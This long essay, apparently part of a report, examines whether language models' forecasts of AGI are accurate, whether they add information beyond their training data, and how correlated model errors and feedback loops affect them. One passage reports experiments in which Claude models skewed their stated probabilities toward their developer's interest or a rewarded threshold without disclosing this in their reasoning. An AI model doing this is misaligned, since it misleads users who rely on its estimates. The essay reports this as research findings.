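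| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.0740 | Not asked |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1035 | Not asked |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |
| Market price | Not available | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |

The system was about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, but less accurate than the market price on heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology. That set has only 322 markets, fewer than the number of forecasts suggests, because the system forecast each one at five different dates.

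Almost all of these results come from backtesting, so the system might have found information from after the forecast date. In a small live test in August 2025, where this was impossible, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111 on the 64 markets that closed within days. This difference is too small to rule out chance.

### What makes forecasts more accurate

Stronger models help. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt but different models or search tools. The best one used GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort and came 18th overall. A similarly simple bot had come second in mid-2025, but by spring 2026 most other entrants had moved on to newer models and more elaborate systems.

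Higher reasoning effort also improved the scores of all eight models that Metaculus entered in that tournament at both standard and higher settings. On a scale where the average entrant scores zero, it raised GPT-5.1's score from 4.6 to 11.3. Kauk found that reasoning effort barely changed the answers to a question about extinction. The two results are compatible, because ordinary questions come with news to analyse and rules to interpret, which give a model more to work on than a one-line question about the distant future.

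Retrieval can affect accuracy even more. In the live test of the *AIA Forecaster*, turning off search raised the Brier score from 0.1002 to 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The effect was much smaller on the 498 ForecastBench questions. The score there was 0.1230 without search, 0.1140 when the model could choose its own searches and follow up on the results, and 0.1174 with a fixed set of three searches from the same provider.

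Averaging repeated runs improves accuracy modestly, but having a model combine the forecasts can undo that gain. A model that read ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean's 0.1140, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that could run new searches to settle disagreements among the forecasts did better, at 0.1125. Adding more bots doesn't always help. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten.

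Another gain comes from correcting the final number. The Bridgewater researchers found that models hedge towards 50%, so they moved every forecast away from it by multiplying its log-odds by √3:

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

This adjustment turns 60% into 67%, and it improved the score on the ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It would also cut the 2024 study's median AGI forecast from 12.25% to 3.2%. That is a large change to base on evidence from other kinds of questions, and nobody knows whether models' AGI forecasts are too close to 50%.

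### Does it help if models discuss their forecasts?

The AI Roundtable's debates let models see each other's answers about AGI before giving a final one. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tests whether this kind of exchange improves accuracy, using 202 settled questions from a Metaculus tournament. In groups of three, each model made a forecast, read the group's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

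The researchers measured log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

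Discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models by about 4% but didn't help groups made up of copies of the same model. The improvement is small. In the first row, the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. The improvement is also less certain than the p-value suggests, because the researchers tested four conditions without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four was that low.

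Using different models seems to have helped about as much as the discussion did. With the same information, mixed groups scored 0.501 before they exchanged views, and groups of copies of one model scored 0.525. This is another reason to put the AGI question to models from several developers, though a debate between them is optional.

Adding background information to the prompt made no clear difference to accuracy, which surprised Schneider and Schramm. A model had condensed this information from people's comments on Metaculus and may have dropped useful details, so the result may not apply to prompts with better-retrieved information.

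### How a test can make a forecaster look better than it is

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues describe several ways test scores can mislead. The most serious is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model before it answers.

A model can get the answer to a settled question from its training data, which may cover events after its official cutoff, or from search. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but web pages change after publication and often carry the wrong date. For example, a search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. The ranking of old pages can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only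 with the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Bridgewater team estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% for every question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. So leakage through search probably doesn't explain the *AIA Forecaster*'s results, although this check can't detect what the model already knew from training.

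The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. If a backtest run before the deadline includes "Will AGI arrive by 2030?", the answer must be "yes", because only the arrival of AGI could have settled the question by then.

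Live tournaments avoid leakage, but a system can still match the crowd without any forecasting skill by copying the current market price. On the 76 market questions, the *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.085 without market prices and 0.075 with them, so it needed human forecasts to roughly match the superforecasters' score of 0.074.

Luck can also put a forecaster at the top of a ranking. In 2023, a forecaster could have answered many questions about US politics in 2025 by treating one party's victory in the 2024 election as certain. If that party won, all the related forecasts would have looked very accurate. Questions about AI similarly depend on the overall speed of progress, so twenty of them reveal much less about a forecaster's skill than twenty unrelated questions would.

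The average Brier score mostly reflects questions near 50%, while many AGI forecasts are close to zero. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every coin toss scores 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. A high leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 3% event from a 12% one.

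### Questions about AI progress

The settled questions most similar to the AGI question are about what AI systems will be able to do in a year or so. Forecasts on these questions have been less accurate. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.95², or about 0.90.

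One such miss doesn't prove much, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. But most of the misses are in the same direction, and Todd found the same bias in human forecasts, which models learn from. Some human forecasts have been accurate. The forecasters Epoch AI surveyed expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

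Favoring the status quo, a habit that works well on other questions, may be part of the cause. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolve to "no", but worse for a field where the trend has sped up. Someone could easily test this by running the same bots with and without that sentence on a set of questions about AI capabilities.

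AI is only one of 17 subject categories in Metaculus's tournaments, and some of the AI questions are really about companies. Two examples from spring 2026 are whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the US would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Forecasting these takes knowledge of business and politics. A system could get both right and still be very bad at predicting when AI will be able to do a scientist's job.

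### Does the skill carry over to AGI?

Whether AGI will arrive by 2030 differs from a typical tournament question in several ways. The spring tournament's questions opened between January and mid-April 2026 and were settled by the end of May, so the forecasts covered at most five months. The models in the 2024 study were forecasting six and a half years ahead. Most tournament questions also have precedents, such as earlier elections or last month's petrol price, and rules that usually give a clear answer. Only one of the 100 questions that Metaculus gave its professionals in spring was too ambiguous to score, whereas people would probably argue for years about whether a system counted as AGI.

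There is some direct evidence that forecasting skill doesn't automatically transfer from one kind of question to another. Around the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander reports that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Many AGI forecasts are also conditional, because they assume that governments don't slow AI development or that investment continues.

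Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but biased in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. It found that crowds were generally well calibrated across the 12 domains but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Those were human crowds, but there is no obvious reason why models that learn from human forecasts would avoid such biases.

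Waiting for the deadline won't settle much either. Take two forecasts from the 2024 study, Reka Core's 3% and the median of 12.25%.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Brier score of 3% | Brier score of 12.25% | How strongly the outcome favours one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0.0009 | 0.0150 | 3%, by a factor of 1.1 |
| AGI | 0.9409 | 0.7700 | 12.25%, by a factor of 4.1 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio. The first forecast gave "no AGI" a 97% chance and the second gave it 87.75%, so the ratio is 0.97 / 0.8775 = 1.1 if AGI does not arrive and 0.1225 / 0.03 = 4.1 if it does.

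If AGI hasn't arrived, someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible beforehand should move only from 50% to 52.5% in favour of the lower one, even though the higher forecast's Brier score will be about 17 times as large. It would take 30 independent events of this kind, none of which happened, to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If AGI does arrive, the same person should move to 80% in favour of the higher forecast, even though that forecast gave AGI only a 12.25% chance.

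A defender of the models can reply that a good record is still some reason to trust them. If a model is well calibrated across hundreds of questions on many subjects, its probability for a new question is a sensible starting point. The skills behind such a record, such as reading the criteria closely, looking for comparable cases and not overreacting to news, also help with questions about AGI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions too, and nobody has a record of predicting AGI.

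This reply seems right but limited. It justifies giving a well-tested system's AGI forecast about as much weight as a superforecaster's, and rather more than an untested guess, but not trusting the difference between 3% and 12%. The record on AI progress also suggests that forecasts about AI capabilities may be too low.

The forecasting record also supports trust only in the kind of system that achieved it. The best performers search for news, combine many runs and often correct the result. The models in the AGI polls mostly answered once, from memory, and the sixteen from 2024 date from when the best bots were clearly behind the professionals. Alexander puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems, so a current model with web access may come close. Anyone who wants to rely on this record would need to put the AGI question to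 a system of that kind. They could also ask it a few dozen questions about AI capabilities that resolve within a year, which would show well before 2030 whether its forecasts of AI progress are too slow.

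## Whether the forecasts carry information beyond the training data

Someone who says that a model's AGI forecast "adds information" could mean any of three things:

- The forecast contains information about AGI that is in neither the training data nor the prompt.
- It contains more than the human forecasts published in the training data.
- It tells a particular reader something new.

A model that can't search the web has no information beyond its training data and prompt. It could still make better forecasts than the published ones, though nobody has shown this for AGI. It can much more easily tell a reader something new, since that depends on what the reader already knows.

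### A limit from information theory

Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let W be the year AGI arrives, X everything that goes into a model, and Y the model's forecast. The data-processing inequality, as stated in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

A model's forecast can't contain more information about AGI than its inputs do, however the model processes them. A summary of a detective's case file may be easier to use than the file, but it can't contain a real clue that the file lacks. Random sampling doesn't add information, because the random choices are unrelated to when AGI will arrive.

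With web search, a language model's forecast can reflect news from after the training cutoff, but it still can't contain information that is in neither the training data nor the pages retrieved.

X has to include everything that shaped the model, not just text written by people. Developers also train models on exercises that software can mark automatically, such as programming problems. If these exercises have made a model unusually good at AI research, the model itself is evidence about AI progress that may not appear in any published document. That evidence still comes from training, so the inequality holds.

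The inequality also doesn't measure how much of the available information people have already used. The training data covers far more research papers, test results and company accounts than any human forecaster could read. Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) gives the example of multiplying 3 by 5 to get 15. The question already determines the answer, but people still find the calculation useful, so whether information increases depends on who is using the result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the related argument that even a deterministic program can create information for observers with limited computing time.

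### Combining evidence that nobody has combined

A model could improve on every published forecast without any new evidence. Suppose three experts each start at 10% for AGI by some date. One studies chips, another algorithms and the third investment. Each finds evidence that triples the odds, so each publishes a forecast of 25%. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, someone who reads all the experts' work should multiply the original odds by 27, which gives 75%. Averaging the published forecasts would still give 25%.

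If the experts had all relied on the same evidence, a forecast of 25% would be correct and one of 75% would be badly overconfident. The model therefore has to estimate how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which is hard for people too.

Models can do some of this kind of synthesis. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on data that only implied certain facts. The models could then state those facts and combine them with other knowledge without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5. However, the five tasks were artificial, and an inferred fact is easier to check than a judgment based on conflicting evidence about AGI.

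Models can also miss a simple inference from a few documents. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 and later gave the same results to several models. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the event required exactly 226. Three models still gave it a 43–60% chance, while the market gave it 6%.

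A fairer test of synthesis from memory compares a model's forecasts with what the crowd believed at the model's training cutoff, so that the crowd has no later news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) made this comparison for 15 models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and found that the models were still substantially less accurate than the market. It also found that large commercial models' advantage over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Much of the large models' apparently better judgement on older questions was probably memory of the outcomes.

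### Signs that models repeat published forecasts

Kauk doubts that the models' 10% estimate of extinction risk is an independent judgement. In the poll of 241 models, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. That is probably a lower bound on the influence of such sources, since the explanations were limited to 150 words, Kauk did not analyse the models' longer reasoning, and a model can repeat a number without naming its source. But mentioning a survey doesn't prove that the model copied its answer.

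Newer models also agree more closely with each other, possibly because they share more training data, including published estimates, or because their developers use similar methods in later training. Kauk writes that a model's answer plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by this later training.

In the survey that supplied the question, the researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The typical model's answer lies between the two, so it can't be a simple copy of either average. The models may be blending many sources, or repeating a round number that appears often in discussions of the subject.

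Other forecasts provide similar evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with those of human forecasters on Metaculus, by subject. Before the launch of ChatGPT, the human crowd overestimated the probability of technology events by an average of 25 percentage points. The models, which answered the questions years later, overestimated it by almost exactly the same amount. Across five subjects, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. Five subjects are very few, and the human figure for technology comes from only 16 questions, but the pattern is what one would expect if models had learned people's biases along with their knowledge.

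Newer models mostly give earlier dates for AGI, as newer published forecasts do. This is the main sign that the models are repeating those forecasts, though newer evidence of AI progress could also explain it.

### Signs of something more

Models may have some information about their own abilities. Kauk cites experiments in which models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly, describe habits they had acquired in training, and predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models could. If such self-knowledge grows with capability, a recent model's forecast could be based partly on information about its own abilities, as well as on what people have written about AI.

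Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of extinction risk. The analysis allowed for differences between developers, so the result isn't simply due to one cautious company selling expensive models. The more capable models may give higher estimates because they understand AI's abilities better.

Kauk qualifies both arguments. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, and other research describes models' introspection as unreliable and dependent on context. The pattern of answers "would fit this possibility but does not show it". A more expensive model might simply have memorized more of what people have written about AI risk.

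Even if a model could accurately assess its own abilities, such as whether it can complete a day's programming work, this would be of limited use for dating AGI, because the forecast also depends on how quickly its successors will improve. Some models in the fifty-model poll could not correctly state the current year, which gives little reason to think they can assess their own abilities accurately.

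A direct test would be to have models predict their scores on a range of new tasks, then check whether the models that predict more accurately also give different AGI dates. The tasks would have to be unpublished so that the models could not rely on memory. Even a strong relationship would not show whether those dates were more accurate.

### What developers' later training adds

Fine-tuning after a model's initial training can change what it says about AI without making its forecast better informed. For example, a developer could train a model to sound cautious about AGI, and the model's answer would then reflect the developer's choices more than evidence about AGI.

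*Value Leakage* gives some evidence that such effects influence the probabilities models state. In one experiment, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models took the question to be about the named company's prospects, which would be a legitimate reason for a different answer. That explanation is weaker for the paper's AGI question, which asked about success by any company and produced a similar pattern.

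The bias wasn't reliably visible in the written reasoning. On the bubble question, the Claude models' reasoning often included a conflict of interest without indicating that it had affected their estimates. On the AGI question, the reasoning mostly contained no reference to the conflict.

In an artificial example from the same paper, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots there are on all living giraffes and said that an answer below 40 million would send money to a good cause. A summary of its reasoning starts at 54 million, then goes through 52.6, 48 and 41 million before settling on 36 million. Along the way, the model calls 48 million its "honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". An AGI forecast has just as many adjustable assumptions, so a model could reach a convenient date in the same way.

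These experiments don't identify which stage of training produced the preferences. Comparing a model's AGI forecasts before and after its later training would help, but outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models. A large change would show that the training affected the forecast, though not which version was more accurate.

### How 241 models can count as one

When many independent forecasters agree, their agreement is good evidence because their individual errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel. If n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

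effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this gives 241 / 193 = 1.25.

| Number of models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| 241 | 4.9 | 1.99 | 1.25 |

The effective number of models cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between models, no matter how many are added. At a correlation of 0.8, going from 16 models to 241 barely increases the effective number.

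Correlated errors also make the spread of answers misleading, because the spread shows only the part of the error that the models don't share. The average answers of Kauk's 241 models had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the overall mean would typically be within about 0.3 points of the best possible estimate. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the same spread would imply a typical error of about 9 points.

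Nobody can yet measure how correlated the models' errors are on AGI forecasts, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. On 568 settled questions, the errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as about 1.2 independent models (Spiro gives 1.3). Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds.

A high correlation on such questions doesn't prove that the models copied the same sources. Two people who know that a coin is fair but can't predict its tosses will both say 50% every time, so their errors will be identical even if they have never met. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from this kind of shared uncertainty.

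Questions with a fixed answer avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. When each model's runs were averaged, the errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Runs of the same model varied almost independently around that model's average. Averaging repeated answers therefore removed the random part of the error and left the part that the models shared.

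*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. The closer agreement among Kauk's newer models could therefore reflect shared errors, even if each model is better.

An accurate model is especially valuable when it disagrees with the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. On their scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third-best model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3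 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models made similar forecasts. On AGI, nobody knows which of the dissenting models are accurate, so an unusual date isn't necessarily useful.

### Does adding a model improve a crowd's forecast?

The direct way to test whether a model's forecasts contain information that published forecasts lack is to combine a model's forecast with a human one and see whether accuracy improves. A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the combined forecast if it is right often enough when the crowd is wrong.

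Let g be the crowd's probability and f the model's. A simple combination is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the weight on the model. At λ = 0, the model has no influence. If the weight that gives the best Brier score on new questions is reliably above zero, the model's disagreements with the crowd contain useful information.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on 4,974 resolved questions about events other than AGI. Most of the existing forecasts came from prediction markets and human crowds, and about a tenth from statistical models. Four open models from the gpt-oss and Llama families answered without access to web search or the existing forecast. Their official training cutoffs were at least 31 days before the forecast date. For each question, the researchers set the weights using only questions that had already resolved.

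| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, after calibration | 0.0757 | – |
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.9% worse |
| Combination | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

The 95% interval for the improvement is 1.8% to 4.9%. A model can therefore be much worse than a crowd and still improve the crowd's forecast. Some of the improvement came from allowing negative weights, which move the combined forecast away from a model's answer. With only positive weights, the improvement was 2.5%.

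The models added more to the human forecast when fewer people had contributed to it. Together they received a weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a crowd gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and a model's forecast is 30%, a weight of 0.20 would move the combined forecast to 14%, and a weight of 0.03 would move it to 10.6%. AGI is probably closer to the questions with the most participation, since thousands of researchers and forecasters have already given their views.

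Tiwari and colleagues ran a separate test on 1,173 later questions. The improvement was similar in size, but its interval included zero. Because the models answered questions about past events, some outcomes may have leaked into their training data despite the cutoff rule.

*AIA Forecaster* found that the best combination of its system's forecasts and market prices on busy markets gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67. This improved the Brier score to 0.106, from 0.111 for the market alone. On a smaller set of market questions, where the system already beat the market, combining the two was slightly less accurate than using the system alone.

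Without search results, none of the models Tao and colleagues tested did better than answering 50% every time. With search results, all of them improved but still did worse than the market, and even a combination weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone. Only 144 of the questions had a usable outcome, so the study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Tiwari and colleagues found. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best human's ranking of business ventures with the best model's gave a worse ranking than the model's alone.

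These studies suggest that models' forecasts can contain a little more information than a crowd's, mostly on questions where few people have made forecasts. They give less reason to expect this of AGI forecasts. The best counterargument is that human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a model could correct that error. But a model trained on their forecasts may well repeat it.

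Tiwari and colleagues found that showing the models the existing forecast before they answered roughly halved the value of combining it with the models' own forecasts. Anyone who wants a second opinion on AGI would therefore do better to leave Metaculus dates out of the prompt and compare the answers afterwards.

### Tests for AGI forecasts

The combination test needs settled questions, but other experiments could at least show whether a model is repeating published AGI dates.

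Kauk suggests testing whether models' risk estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. For AGI, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on normal data and one on the same data without forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Both datasets would include research papers, test results and news about AI. If the filtered model's dates scattered widely while the normal model's clustered around a year common in published forecasts, the cluster would mostly reflect those forecasts. If both models gave similar dates, they would not need explicit forecasts to reach them.

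The filter would be hard to build because an article about a company's spending can imply a date for AGI without stating one, and removing every such article would also remove evidence. Training two large models is expensive, while small ones may not reason well enough for the result to apply to current systems. Even if the two models gave similar dates, both could be wrong.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help test whether their forecasts add information. If models only repeat published dates, their forecasts should follow human ones with a delay. If a model adds information, its forecasts should sometimes change before human ones do. For example, a model with training data ending in October 2025 that answered 2031 without searching would have anticipated much of the Metaculus date's later move from 2033 to 2030.

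One such success could be luck, so the test needs many models and several revisions. The models should also be the same size, because otherwise a difference in ability could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge. Official cutoffs are also a problem because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a cutoff may describe only the initial training data, while later data from users contains a little information about subsequent events.

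Moving before the crowd is also weaker evidence than being right, since the crowd may move in the wrong direction. Still, this test gives results within months. Tao and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary questions, simulating a bet whenever a model's forecast differed from the market's by more than five percentage points. For every model, the bets lost money if sold at the next update, usually two days later, partly because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast.

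A researcher could ask the same model for an AGI date without search, with search that excludes pages containing AGI forecasts, and with unrestricted search. If the date changed only with unrestricted search and moved towards the Metaculus date, the model would be copying the crowd's forecast. If it changed as soon as the model could read technical news, the news itself would seem to matter. Saving the search results, as Tao and colleagues did, would let other models read exactly the same pages.

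The *AIA Forecaster* experiments show why the middle condition is necessary. On 1,750 open markets, the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 30 percentage points without search and 23 with it. The researchers had blocked the main prediction-market sites, but the system could still have found the odds quoted elsewhere. The smaller gap doesn't show whether it did that or read the same news as the traders.

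### What a reader can learn

A forecast can be useful to a reader even if it contains nothing original. Someone who assumes that AGI is centuries away and gets an answer of 2035 learns that a system trained on a great deal of human writing gives a much earlier date. The same answer may teach nothing to a reader who already follows the subject. For instance, Sonar Pro's answer of 2033 in Opper's poll came from Metaculus, so it was new only to people who hadn't seen that date.

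Models can also help people forecast better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's accuracy even when its instructions made it overconfident. The experiment didn't show why. The assistant may have supplied useful facts, or people may have thought harder about the questions.

For AGI, a model's summary of the arguments may therefore be more useful than its number, because a reader can check whether an argument about computing power or robotics is correct but can't check a date such as 2035. If the date comes from a human survey or a forecasting site, it is better to read the original, which gives the definition of AGI it used and the date of the forecast.

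### When model forecasts become training data

Model forecasts are now public. Opper's polls are online, Kauk has published every model's answers, and articles repeat the numbers. Later models may learn from this text. People may also consult a chatbot before answering a survey or forecasting on Metaculus, and their answers are then recorded as human opinion.

Readers can count the same evidence several times. Suppose a reader starts at 1% for AGI by some date and raises this to 10% after seeing a crowd's forecast. That multiplies the odds by 11. A model that has learned from the same crowd also outputs 10%. If the reader treats the model as a separate source with equally strong evidence, the odds go up by another factor of 11 and the probability becomes 55%. Few people would do this calculation explicitly, but the same mistake can make them far too confident in a number they have seen before.

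The loop could also slow corrections. Suppose the latest evidence points to 2030, but models trained on older text predict 2033. If forecasters give the models' date a weight of one third, they publish 2031, and the next models are trained on that date. The error falls from three years to one, and to four months after another round. If forecasters instead gave the models' date a weight of 90% and the evidence only 10%, the error would still be more than two years after two rounds.

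There is little evidence that language models have influenced crowd forecasts yet. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those that models later gave, mostly because the crowd's later forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the crowd's later forecasts date from early 2023, when few people used chatbots for forecasting.

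Surveys could guard against feedback between human and model forecasts by asking people for their own forecast before they consult a model, then recording whether they change it. Publishers of model forecasts could label each number with the model, the date and any human forecasts the model had been exposed to. Developers could then exclude those numbers from training, or at least avoid treating them as new evidence. These steps would not make forecasts that people have already made with a chatbot's help independent, so surveys from before chatbots became common will remain useful for comparison.
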